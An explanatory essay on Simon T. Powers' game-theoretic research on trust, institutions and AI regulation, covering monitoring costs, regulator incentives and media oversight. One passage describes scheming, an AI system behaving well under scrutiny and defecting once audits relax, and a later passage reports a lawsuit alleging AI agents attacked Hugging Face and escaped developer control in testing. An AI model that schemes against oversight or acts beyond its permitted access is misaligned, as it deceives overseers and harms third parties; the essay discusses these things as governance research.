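# Simon T. Powers on why regulation alone cannot make AI trustworthy

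## Simon Powers' research and what he means by trust and institutions

Simon T. Powers is a computer scientist at the University of Stirling in Scotland. He builds mathematical models of how cooperation, institutions and trust arise among self-interested individuals, and he applies those models to artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks societies should aim for justified trust in AI rather than simply more trust. Trust is justified when the evidence about a system, its developer and its overseers supports it. He also holds that regulation alone cannot produce justified trust, a claim that Powers, Linnyk and colleagues (2023) put in the subtitle of *The Stuff We Swim in*.

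Powers received his doctorate from the University of Southampton in 2010, with a thesis on why evolution would favour cooperative groups. He worked with Joanna Bryson at the University of Bath and, until 2015, with Laurent Lehmann in the ecology and evolution department at the University of Lausanne. He then moved to Edinburgh Napier University, where he described his field as "computational social, political, and economic science". In his biography there, he asked whether computers can formalise values such as justice and fairness, and how knowledge of human institutions could help engineers build systems in which independent artificial agents cooperate. The applications he had in mind were smart electricity grids, community energy schemes and cloud computing. He is now Lecturer in Trustworthy Computer Systems at Stirling.

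Nearly everything Powers publishes has several authors. He led the papers on institutions and two magazine articles on trust in AI. He is last and corresponding author on the main game-theoretic papers about trust, and one of many authors on several others.

### Rules that people have reason to keep

Powers set out with Lehmann and the anthropologist Carel van Schaik to explain why huge numbers of unrelated strangers rely on one another for food, shelter and trade. Their answer is institutions, which they define in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2016) by two linked games. In the political game, members of a group bargain over rules. In the economic game, they hunt, farm or trade under those rules, which determine what each kind of behaviour earns. A group may play the economic game daily and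 the political one once in several generations. They adapt this definition, which covers the rule-making as well as the rules, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2021), in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, count customs and taboos as institutional rules, alongside constitutions. They distinguish rules that the state enforces, such as taxes, from rules that people enforce privately, such as the reputation system on eBay or the conduct rules of Wikipedia. In this sense, AI regulation, with its certification, audits and penalties, is one of several institutions that affect how a developer behaves.

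The argument for why rules help starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by cheating ("defecting") whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Self-interested players who meet only once will cheat each other. According to the folk theorem, a basic result about repeated games, cooperation can still hold if the players keep meeting, care about later rounds and can find out what others have done, because a player who cheats then loses everyone else's cooperation.

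Real groups often don't meet those conditions, and Powers and colleagues collect cases in which rules supplied what was missing. In villages of the Italian Alps between 1200 and 1800, most communities required a majority vote of the other villagers before anyone could buy or sell rights to the common land. Families therefore stayed in the same village and had to care about their standing there for generations. Groups that share irrigation water or grazing land appoint monitors and hold assemblies, which spread news of who has taken too much. Even when people expect to keep dealing with each other and have good information, the folk theorem allows infinitely many stable outcomes, many hardly better than general cheating. Talking lets a group settle on one of the good ones.

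Powers and his co-authors use "social contract" in the economist Ken Binmore's sense, to mean the stable pattern of behaviour on which a group has settled. People keep to it because, given what everyone else is doing, nobody gains by departing from it, so it needs no formal agreement or outside enforcement. A society whose members cheat one another also has a social contract, though a poor one, and institutions are the means of moving to a better one.

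Enforcing rules takes time and money, however, and Powers argues that lasting institutions pay whoever does it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described small communities that let whoever catches a cheat keep part of the fine. In medieval Europe the Law Merchant, a system of private courts for traders, worked even though its judges could not collect fines by force. Traders could pay to register a complaint, or to find out whether a prospective partner had complaints outstanding. They paid their fines because an unpaid fine ruined a reputation that was worth more than the fine. Powers' later insistence that an AI regulator needs a reason to enforce its own rules follows the same reasoning.

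In *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, Powers and Lehmann (2013) modelled groups that create institutions while their populations grow and shrink. Groups whose rules solved their collective problems grew larger, and migrants carried the rules elsewhere. But bargaining becomes harder as groups grow, and powerful people can skew how rules are made. Once farming allowed some people to store a surplus, leaders could write economic rules in their own favour. In *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*, Powers (2018) proposed a framework for modelling this contest over the rules.

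All of this depends on the disputed premise that people dealing with non-relatives mostly follow their own material interest. A rival school of cultural evolution holds that people copy the majority or the prestigious, and will keep a norm even against their own interest. If that school is right, rules could hold without paying anyone to enforce them, and Powers would have less reason to worry about regulators' incentives. In their 2021 review, Powers and colleagues conclude that self-interest dominates, but some of their evidence is mixed. In the 2016 paper, they note that children start to weigh a partner's past behaviour at about three, which fits self-interest, and begin policing the rules of made-up games at the same age, which fits the rival view about as well.

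### Trust as checking less

When Powers turned to machines, he was working with a term, trust, that had too many meanings. He co-wrote *Trusting Intelligent Machines* (2018) with Andras, Esterle and nine others, all listed alphabetically. The article starts from the problem that people now use systems whose workings they cannot fully follow, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose moves even experts struggle to retrace. It describes trust in the social world as expecting cooperative and non-hostile behaviour. It says psychologists treat trust as something learned from experience, philosophers as risk-taking on the basis of a moral relationship, and economists as a calculation about incentives.

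Powers settled on a narrower definition of trust, one that lets an observer measure it. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) state it most fully in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. They object to the usual practice in economics of counting a cooperative move as trust, because cooperation is a result and trust is one of its causes. They also object to defining trust as a state of mind, because nobody can observe that state in a person or a large language model (LLM). They define trust as reduced monitoring of a partner's actions, on the everyday principle that "If I trust you then I don't have to keep checking what you're doing". The idea goes back to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a shortcut that spares people from working out every way an interaction might go.

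Trust is useful as a shortcut only if checking on the other party takes time, money or effort, which Perret and colleagues call the monitoring cost. Game theorists usually assume that a player learns without effort or expense whether the other one cooperated. Perret and colleagues point out that a customer has to spend time finding out whether goods bought online are genuine, and that a listener can hardly tell whether a streaming service recommends a song because someone paid for the promotion. An experimenter can then measure trust by how often a person chooses not to check. In one investment-game experiment they cite, players acquired less information about their partner's record when they had to pay for it, and less again in later rounds.

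The measure does not show whether a person stopped checking because of a good record, out of boredom, or because checking is hopeless. This problem does not arise in the models, because the modeller writes the reason into the strategy.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), on which Powers is one of three equal last authors, applies the definition of trust as reduced monitoring to users and AI developers. Bashir and colleagues note that earlier evolutionary models of AI governance treated trust as a user's one-off decision to adopt a system. Powers also co-authored *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2026), which models regulators alongside users and developers but does not define trust as reduced monitoring.

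### The repeated game

These models use evolutionary game theory, which studies mathematically how strategies spread in a population when people copy those who do better. The modeller lists the available strategies and works out the payoff each earns against the others. Individuals interact, collect payoffs, and occasionally compare themselves with someone else. An individual with payoff f_A copies another with payoff f_B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. At β = 0 the probability is always one half, and at high β people almost always copy someone more successful. Occasionally someone tries a new strategy at random. A strategy is stable if a population using it tends to resist such newcomers. In a finite population, chance can eventually dislodge any strategy, so modellers usually report the share of time that the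 whole population spends using each one.

In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, published in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2021, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) used this method to study when trust is beneficial. Their running example is a sales chatbot, which cooperates by recommending what suits the customer and defects by pushing expensive extras. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the bot and defects by going to a human adviser instead. In each round of their standard case, each side earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. A game lasts 50 rounds on average, and each check on whether the partner cooperated lowers the checking player's payoff by 0.25.

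Of the five competing strategies, two ignore the partner's moves and either always cooperate or always defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then repeats the partner's last move, so it has to check every round. A trust-based cooperator begins as tit-for-tat, but once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by three, it cooperates every round and checks the partner's move with a probability of one in four. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The fifth strategy, trust-based defection, exploits trust-based cooperators by cooperating until they stop checking every round and defecting from then on.

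The payoffs below follow from those numbers for a game of exactly 50 rounds. The last row adds a much more trusting player, who checks only one round in 25.

| Player | Earns with a partner who keeps cooperating | Earns with a partner who defects once trusted | What that defecting partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every round | 37.5 | −10.5 | 4.3 |
| Trusts, checks 1 round in 4 | 46.3 | −12.5 | 10.3 |
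| Trusts, checks 1 round in 25 | 48.8 | −25.5 | 44.9 |

With an honest partner, moderate trust scores nearly nine points more than constant checking, entirely because it requires less monitoring. With a dishonest partner it scores only two points less, because checking one round in four exposes the cheating after about four rounds. Most of what both strategies lose to a dishonest partner comes from continuing to check someone who never reforms, so these figures overstate the loss for anyone who could walk away. If these are the only two kinds of partner, moderate trust does better than constant checking unless more than four partners in five are dishonest.

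Moving from moderate to near-total trust is much less worthwhile. It gains 2.5 points with an honest partner but loses 13 with a dishonest one, who can now cheat freely for about 21 rounds. On average, the move stops being beneficial once roughly one partner in six is dishonest. It also more than quadruples the cheat's own earnings, which matters in a population where people copy those who succeed.

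Han and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, where trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy for monitoring costs up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did just as well when monitoring was free, but it declined sharply as the cost rose. At high costs permanent defection dominated, although the availability of trust-based strategies still raised the overall level of cooperation.

In short interactions of about 20 rounds, trust did best when the stakes were moderate. If very little was at stake, checking was not worthwhile and defectors won. If the stakes were a thousand times the standard level, a single betrayal gained so much that the strategy of building trust in order to break it dominated. In longer relationships, trust survived across a wider range of stakes. A customer who relies on a chatbot for routine purchases but not for a multi-million transaction behaves much as the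 model predicts.

### Justified and misplaced trust

In the table, the trusting player has the same evidence after three good rounds and acts the same way in both columns, although the partners differ. Whether the trust is justified therefore depends not just on the truster's attitude but also on how many partners are honest, what they would gain from a betrayal, and how soon a check would catch it. A campaign that persuaded people to check less would raise trust on Powers' measure without making any partner more honest. It would also increase the gains from betrayal and let it go undetected for longer, which could draw more partners into cheating over time. Han and colleagues observed this directly. When the monitoring cost was low and trusting players rarely checked, adding trust-based strategies to the population reduced cooperation, because cheats thrived by exploiting those players.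 For any positive monitoring cost, they found that trust-based cooperation did best at an intermediate level of trust.

That level shifts with the situation. Perret and colleagues also ran the model on games in which cheating is less tempting, and found that cutting the checks from one round in four to one in 25 increased cooperation in those games but lowered it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found another advantage of trust, largely unrelated to saving effort. When players sometimes defect by mistake, two tit-for-tat players start retaliating after a single slip, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice the slip and keeps cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust helped most when players slipped in 2 to 3 per cent of their moves.

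People can also trust the wrong partner. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, argue that people ought to treat a language model as a stranger and assess the risk from scratch. Many instead carry over the confidence they already have in calculators or search engines. Someone who has learned over years that a search puts relevant facts at the top now finds a generated summary there and reads it with as little caution. In the repeated game, this is like trusting a new partner because of three good rounds with a different one.

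Perret and colleagues see a similar danger in scheming, the AI safety term for a system behaving well under scrutiny so that it can pursue other aims once oversight relaxes. They equate scheming with trust-based defection, and the cost of an audit with the monitoring cost. The comparison is apt as far as it goes, but Han and colleagues make the auditor's task too easy by assuming that a player who pays to check always learns the truth, which nobody can promise about a complex AI system. They also make the task harder by assuming that the cheat knows exactly when the truster relaxes, which they call the worst case for trust. They advise making AI systems easy to check by keeping their activities transparent to users or to expert auditors bound by a professional code.

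## Why Powers says regulation alone does not justify trust in AI

Powers thinks regulation is at most part of what can justify trust in AI, though the case for it is strong. Most people will never check an AI system themselves, so someone has to do it for them. Supporters of the regulation-first view think a public authority should do this by setting rules for developers and punishing those who break them.

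In *AI and Trust*, a talk published in December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out how many strangers a person relies on in a single morning. Diners don't know the cook in a restaurant, so they rely on the health code the cook works under. Schneier calls this social trust and distinguishes it from trust between friends, which depends on knowing someone's character. Morals and reputation sustain friendships, but he thinks a society of strangers needs laws and security technology. He expects people to mistake AI systems for friends because the systems talk like friends, although companies run them for profit. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel can't tell whether the answer is the best deal or the one that pays the company a commission. Schneier doubts that companies will give up such income voluntarily. He wants transparency and safety laws that bind the companies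 rather than the software, ways to detect violations, and penalties large enough to deter them.

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that most people whom AI affects are not its customers, so they can't police developers by abandoning those they distrust. A job applicant whose CV goes through screening software didn't choose the software and may not know about it, so the developer loses no business if she distrusts it. She also couldn't assess it, let alone every other system that affects her. Knowles and Richards write that "It is not the public's responsibility to keep AI honest." They want developers to document each system in a standard form, and independent experts to audit the documents with the power to act on what they find. Regulators would publicise the systems they reject, and their past decisions would guide later ones, as case law does. The public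 would need to know only that someone competent has checked each system. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining a system's workings to the public could damage trust, by implying that people have to judge it for themselves.

EU policy is based on much the same idea. The European Commission writes on its *AI Act* page that the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

### The triangle, the square and the pentagon

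Powers and colleagues wrote *The Stuff We Swim in* in 2023, when chatbots had only recently become widely used and the EU was still working on its AI Act. They draw the regulation-first view as a triangle, with the regulator, the developer and the AI system at its corners. The regulator sets rules for the developer and certifies the system. Users trust the system because they trust the organisations behind it, which Powers and colleagues call proxy trust. For example, a patient may accept medical software's diagnosis because the software has the CE mark that EU law requires. If trust means checking less, the patient has left the checking to others, and her trust is justified only if they do it.

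Powers and colleagues object that the triangle leaves out the regulator's and developer's own interests, which may not be good for the user. It also leaves out how people use a system. In a survey they cite, 78 per cent of respondents were willing to use ChatGPT to diagnose their own illnesses, although chatbots typically carry a small disclaimer about such uses. Certifying a chatbot as a writing aid would not justify trusting its medical advice.

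In their second picture, the square, the user is in the middle of four agents with their own aims: governments and regulators, powerful organisations (including AI developers), academia, and the commentariat (journalists and other public commentators). Culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology form five background fields around them all. People rarely notice these fields, much as fish rarely notice water, which explains the article's title.

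Academics and journalists matter because they can tell users things that a developer would rather keep quiet, provided they stay independent. Powers and colleagues worry about that independence because companies are taking over basic AI research that universities used to do, and a single owner can buy a platform on which the public forms its opinions. They think the web has concentrated power, though many people once hoped it would spread power more widely.

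The article illustrates the field of culture with the norm "respect the word of elders". When a younger and an older person disagree, the outcome depends on what each knows and wants, but also on this norm, which neither chose and which favours the older one. Modellers usually treat such a norm as a fixed setting that applies to everyone. In models where people help those with a good reputation, for instance, all the players normally judge reputations by the same standard.

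Norms about AI could work in the same way. A law requiring chatbots to show their sources would help in an office where colleagues expect each other to check them, but would change very little in an office without that expectation. This fits Powers' earlier work, which counts customs as institutions alongside statutes, and it is probably the most useful idea in the square.

The third picture, the pentagon, adds technology as a fifth agent. Powers and colleagues argue that AI now changes too fast to be treated as background. Universities are rethinking courses and assessment because of language models, and power is moving to the few companies that can afford to train them. GPT-4 cost 100 million dollars to train. In the drawing, the technology field grows over time and squeezes the other four. Powers and colleagues don't think this is inevitable, and their recommendations aim to reverse it.

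### What the physics adds

Powers and colleagues base the formal version of the pentagon on the physics of many particles. The Boltzmann equation describes how particles change position and momentum when they collide. The Vlasov equation describes how a field, such as gravity, acts on all of them at once. In the analogy, people are the particles, their interactions are the collisions, and culture or technology is the field.

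A modeller can safely treat a norm as constant if it takes decades to shift while people make decisions daily, but not if the field changes as quickly as the people do. Updating people and field in separate steps doesn't fix this, because people may then react to a norm that has already changed. Powers and colleagues therefore propose combining the two equations and writing the technology field as ϕ = ϕ̄ + η, where ϕ̄ is its steady average and η is the fluctuation around it. The model represents the fluctuation as extra "virtual" agents that people interact with, and in this sense technology becomes an agent.

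The article proposes these equations but doesn't solve them or fit them to data. Doing so would first require deciding how to measure the strength of culture, and what a conversation changes in a person, as a collision changes a particle's momentum. The split between ϕ̄ and η also doesn't imply that a growing technology field must shrink the others. Powers and colleagues added that assumption to the drawing themselves. It may be true, but one could as easily draw AI strengthening academia by giving researchers better tools.

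Powers and colleagues also use the word "agent" in two senses. A virtual agent in the physics sense is a way of accounting for a changing background, and it has no goals. They nevertheless offer it as a formal model of why people see chatbots as agents, a psychological question that the equations don't cover.

The remaining point is a sound warning about when a modeller may treat the background as fixed. It also applies to Powers' own repeated games, where payoffs and monitoring costs stay the same while the players adapt. The case against relying on regulation depends on evidence that regulators have aims of their own and that rules arrive too late, not on the physics.

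### Education, coalitions and independent critics

Powers and colleagues recommend civic education first. They compare it to road safety. When cars arrived, few people needed to understand engines, but everyone had to learn how to behave around cars. Schools would teach the use, benefits and ethics of AI from an early age, and adults could learn about them too. People would learn to ask whether a person or a machine made a piece of work, and to notice how technology and corporate power influence their choices. Company directors would learn to recognise "bluewashing", in which a developer makes misleading claims about its ethics.

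The purpose is political as well as protective, because Powers and colleagues hope that informed citizens will form coalitions and change the fields rather than merely respond to them. They suggest using AI to support public consultations, citizen science and deliberative assemblies. They also ask when citizens should be able to demand that a human decide their case, since officials already use AI in areas such as policing and sentencing, often without telling the people concerned. Universities and the media would have to win back influence from the large technology companies.

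They recognise that education may mostly reach people who already have money and schooling, leaving everyone else more exposed than before. Their only plan for avoiding this is to make the teaching accessible, and they don't estimate how much education would change people's behaviour. Road safety is also an awkward comparison for the claim that regulation falls short, because teaching people to cross the road didn't remove the need for brake tests and driving licences.

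A bigger gap is that the 2023 article does not explain who will pay journalists and academics to investigate AI developers, or why they would stay honest. It says only that they should be free of vested interests. In Powers' own work on institutions, rules last if somebody gains by enforcing them, and by that standard the article should have explained these incentives. Powers and his co-authors later formally modelled the incentives of regulators and the media.

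### How late the law has been

Powers and colleagues accept that regulation works in areas that change slowly, citing the link in many countries between compulsory vehicle inspections and fewer road accidents. In fast-moving areas, they argue, people with a lot to gain will find gaps in the rules before regulators do. Their example is the CumEx scandal, in which traders passed shares around at dividend time so that more than one party could reclaim a tax paid only once. The authorities detected the loophole only after traders had started exploiting it.

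These two examples are weak evidence, since the first is a correlation and the second shows only that one set of tax rules had a loophole. Schneier's examples support the opposite view, because aircraft and medicines keep changing and people still trust them largely because of regulation. In those industries, a manufacturer generally has to wait for approval before selling, so a slow regulator delays the company. An AI developer can usually release a product while lawmakers are still drafting rules, so the public bears the consequences of the delay.

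Powers and colleagues call this delay "law lag". It covers the time governments take to draft and pass a law, and they add that courts may then need years to settle what the law means. By December 2026, the claim could be compared with the record.

| Measure | Main requirement | When it applies | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Safety and documentation duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes |
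| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits from 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | Outside auditor to monitor model safety | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No |

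At first sight, Europe fits the claim best. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and the final text appeared in July 2024. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products. An amendment then moved them to the dates in the table, so the last will apply seven years after the proposal.

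The same briefing traces much of the delay to missing technical standards. The Commission asked two standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. CV-sorting and credit-scoring software existed long before chatbots, so this part of the lag has more to do with slow administration than with the pace of technological change.

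Lawmakers reacted faster to the newer technology. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the category that includes the language models behind chatbots. Parliament and the member states added one before they passed the law, and it has applied since August 2025. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also banned apps that make fake nude images, starting in December 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause.

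The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for the opposite reason to most advocates of regulation. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. Powers and colleagues similarly write that late rules often go too far and obstruct useful work, which favours large companies with resources to spare.

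The US states in the table have moved faster than the EU did on high-risk systems, but they impose lighter duties. New York's law covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at 1 million dollars. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, a much weaker deterrent than Schneier had in mind.

Only the White House accord would put outside auditors into the leading companies by the end of 2026. Six of these companies signed it in September, and Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed on dates for the auditors, internal safety teams and minimum standards. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline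 for the auditors to finish. Knowles and Richards wanted auditors backed by an authority that could enforce their findings, but under the accord the companies hire the auditors themselves.

Older laws can fill some of the gap. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that about 700 of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. He sued under a general law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation, court orders, and any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem every major AI lab faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

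This case offers evidence both for and against Powers's argument. The state didn't have to wait for a new AI statute, but it sued after the harm. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, anyone who relied on the company's own disclosures had badly incomplete evidence, as Powers would expect. But it took investigators to get the larger number, which counts in favor of public authority.

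### Whether better regulation would be enough

Federal policy in 2026 gives Powers stronger support than the law-lag argument does. In June, President Trump signed an order letting developers voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says Trump put off signing that draft after industry objected. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had chosen to keep the review framework secret. Although officials had acted quickly enough this time, users could not find out what the government was checking, so a government review gave them little reason to trust a model.

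A defender of the regulation-first view can accept all of this and conclude that the country needs better regulation. If the review is voluntary, Congress can make it compulsory. Senator Josh Hawley said as much when Trump signed the order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and he already had a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced systems. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, also called voluntary reviews insufficient. On this view, slow standards bodies need more staff and small fines need to be larger. The defender would fix these weaknesses rather than replace regulation with public education about AI.

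Powers and colleagues don't want education in place of regulation, so the reply doesn't work against them. They say that strengthening the other fields would allow regulation to have its intended effect. They answer the call for better rules by saying that someone has to want those rules and notice when officials fail to apply them. A government that shortens a review under pressure from industry is unlikely to lengthen it again unless someone else presses it to.

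In September 2026, a coalition of advocates tried to apply pressure by asking Trump to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Powers and colleagues call for this kind of coalition, though the broad civic movement they describe would extend beyond professional advocates, and the letter alone does not show that the pressure worked.

The disagreement is also narrower than the triangle suggests. Schneier wants universities, non-profits or governments to build public AI models as a counterweight to corporate ones. Knowles and Richards welcome lawsuits by members of the public and argue that people trust an institution more when it has checks on its own power. Neither paper assumes that a certificate is enough. The Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* likewise argues that citizens trust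 governance most when they can see it working. That finding concerns how much people trust governance, and their trust is justified only if the enforcement they see is real.

They still differ over how much the public has to do. Knowles and Richards want people to be able to live "unconcerned and unharmed" by AI, with no technical knowledge. Powers and colleagues don't ask for technical knowledge either, but they want citizens to stay concerned, because they expect unwatched regulators to gradually favour their own interests or those of the companies they oversee.

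## What his models show about regulators, users and the media

Since 2024 Powers and his co-authors have used a series of evolutionary game-theory models to examine the idea that regulators need a reason to enforce their own rules. In these models, regulators, developers, users and journalists all pursue their own interests. The papers are large collaborations, and The Anh Han of Teesside University is the corresponding author on most of them.

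### A regulator's reasons to enforce

Alalawi and colleagues released *Trust AI regulation?* as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in 2026. In each round of their game, one user, one developer and one regulator meet. The user adopts the AI system or refuses it. The developer builds it safely, which costs extra, or unsafely. The regulator either pays to monitor developers and fine the unsafe ones, or saves the money. The regulators have their own interests because governments may delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which want to make a profit.

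In the main examples, adopting a safe system is worth 4 to the user. Adoption also earns the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding, for instance from a tax on AI products. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the fine for unsafe development is 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing an offender costs it another 0.5.

In this baseline, a regulator collects its funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement only adds costs and dies out. The size of the fine makes no difference, because the regulator gains nothing from it. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users all adopt the unsafe AI if it is still of some use to them, but none adopt it if it does net harm.

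This result follows almost directly from the assumption that a lax regulator loses nothing, when most real regulators would lose something. It still shows that bigger fines, the usual proposal, would not help if nobody has a reason to impose them.

Alalawi and colleagues then try two ways of giving regulators a reason to enforce the rules. In one, the government rewards a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. In the other, users are discerning: they adopt an AI system only if its regulator has a good reputation. The table shows a regulator's gain from enforcing, calculated from their equations. The last two rows assume that all users are discerning, and the other rows assume that all users adopt.

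| Arrangement | Gain if all developers are unsafe | Gain if all developers are safe |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | −1 | −0.5 |
| Net reward of 1.5 per unsafe developer caught | +1 | −0.5 |
| Discerning users, no reward | +3 | +3.5 |
| Discerning users, no reward, enforcement costs 5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The reward motivates regulators only while there are offenders to catch. Regulators gain from enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers comply when more than a third of regulators enforce. So regulators enforce until developers comply, then stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. The shared fines in Ostrom's communities create much the same incentive.

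Averaged over a full cycle of the model, a third of developers are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine would halve the average rate of enforcement but leave the share of unsafe developers unchanged, because regulators would relax sooner. To reduce unsafe development, the government would have to raise the reward or make enforcement cheaper.

Discerning users break the cycle because a lax regulator then loses its whole adoption income of 4, even when every developer is safe. If the remaining users never adopt, regulators do better by enforcing once roughly one user in seven is discerning. Below that level they have no reason to start enforcing, so a society that begins with very little trust can stay that way.

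The mechanism fails if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the income it protects. When unsafe AI still has some value, discerning users can make things worse by turning down products that would have been of some use to them. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible because evaluating the largest models takes scarce expertise and computing power. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

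The mechanism also requires a regulator whose income depends on whether users trust it. That condition fits a private certifier reasonably well but a public agency poorly, since a legislature rarely cuts an agency's budget because people have stopped using the products it oversees.

### What happens when checking costs something

Discerning users in *Trust AI regulation?* learn a regulator's reputation without reducing their payoff. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir and colleagues have users check the developer instead, which does reduce their payoff. They also replace the regulator, as a player, with a fixed penalty on unsafe developers.

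Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds and follows one of five strategies. Some users always adopt the product and others never do, regardless of the evidence. Tit-for-tat and trust-based adoption are almost the same as in the sales-chatbot game, and trusting users again check about one round in four. Distrusting users, who are new in this game, start like tit-for-tat users, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they give up on the product and check only occasionally whether it has improved.

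Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes in which all users behave alike and so do all developers.

| Stable outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and AI is unsafe | Unsafe AI does users net harm |
| Everyone adopts, and AI is unsafe | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts, and AI is safe | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

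Bashir and colleagues conclude that neither regulation alone nor blind trust is enough, and that users must be able to check at least occasionally. Their stability result supports regulation more strongly than this conclusion suggests. Once the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the safe outcome is stable even though users adopt AI without ever checking it, as a supporter of the regulation-first view would predict.

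In *Trust or Check?*, however, every unsafe developer whose product a user adopts incurs the penalty automatically, without anyone having to detect the offence or decide to punish it. With real enforcers, the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If only a third of regulators enforce, a fine of 1.5 deters no more than a guaranteed fine of 0.5, which equals the cost of safety in both papers. *Trust or Check?* therefore supports regulation that someone reliably enforces, and *Trust AI regulation?* explains why reliable enforcement may be hard to get.

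Users' vigilance still matters in two situations. When unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is high enough, both safe AI and no adoption are stable outcomes, and users who check can shift the population towards the safe one. When the penalty is too low, users have to enforce safety themselves. Bashir and colleagues simulated this case with a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5.

Developers do better by being safe if at least about one user in nine checks and the rest adopt blindly. On average over the ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves. A safe developer earns 3.5 from either. The users who check protect everyone else, but checking lowers their own payoff, so users who don't check do slightly better.

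When the monitoring cost was low, this hardly mattered, and developers quickly became safe. At a cost of 0.5, an eighth of what safe AI is worth to a user, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once developers were safe, developers exploited them, and the more vigilant strategies came back. At a cost of 1, most users came to adopt AI without checking, then developers became unsafe, and then users abandoned the technology.

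Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with reinforcement learning, in which each simulated user and developer learns by trial and error from its own payoffs instead of copying others. Safe development held up better than it had with copying: it largely survived a monitoring cost of 1, weakened at 1.5 and broke down at 2. The simulated users tried a random strategy 1 per cent of the time, so some kept checking even when it wasn't worthwhile. When Bashir and colleagues raised the rate of random choices to 10 per cent, 56 per cent of developers still developed safely at a cost of 2. With faster learning and hardly any random choices, safe development broke down at a cost of 1.

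So it matters a great deal how much money or effort checking takes, and whether anyone checks for reasons other than immediate gain. Curious customers or professional testers would have the same effect as those random choices.

### Journalists as checkers

Few users can investigate a developer or a regulator, so Powers and his co-authors look to commentators to do it for them. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators to the game as a fourth population with interests of their own. A commentator can give up some payoff to investigate and always get the answer right, or guess and be wrong half the time. Commentators gain reputation for correct recommendations and lose it for wrong ones, but only if users are listening.

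Someone who guesses is right half the time without investigating, so investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than half the combined value of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. In the models' high-cost case, an investigation costs 5, so the combined value has to exceed 10, whereas safe AI is worth only 4 to a user. If half the audience stops listening, the required value doubles.

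Balabanova and colleagues compare commentators who investigate developers with commentators who investigate regulators. When commentators report on developers, users avoid unsafe products, so developers can sell only safe ones. This safe outcome is stable if investigating is worthwhile for commentators and developers earn more from sales than they spend on safety. It doesn't require fines, and regulators stop enforcing because developers are already complying.

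For regulators to keep working when commentators report on them, the fine must also exceed the cost of safety, and enforcement must cost less than the regulator earns from adoption.

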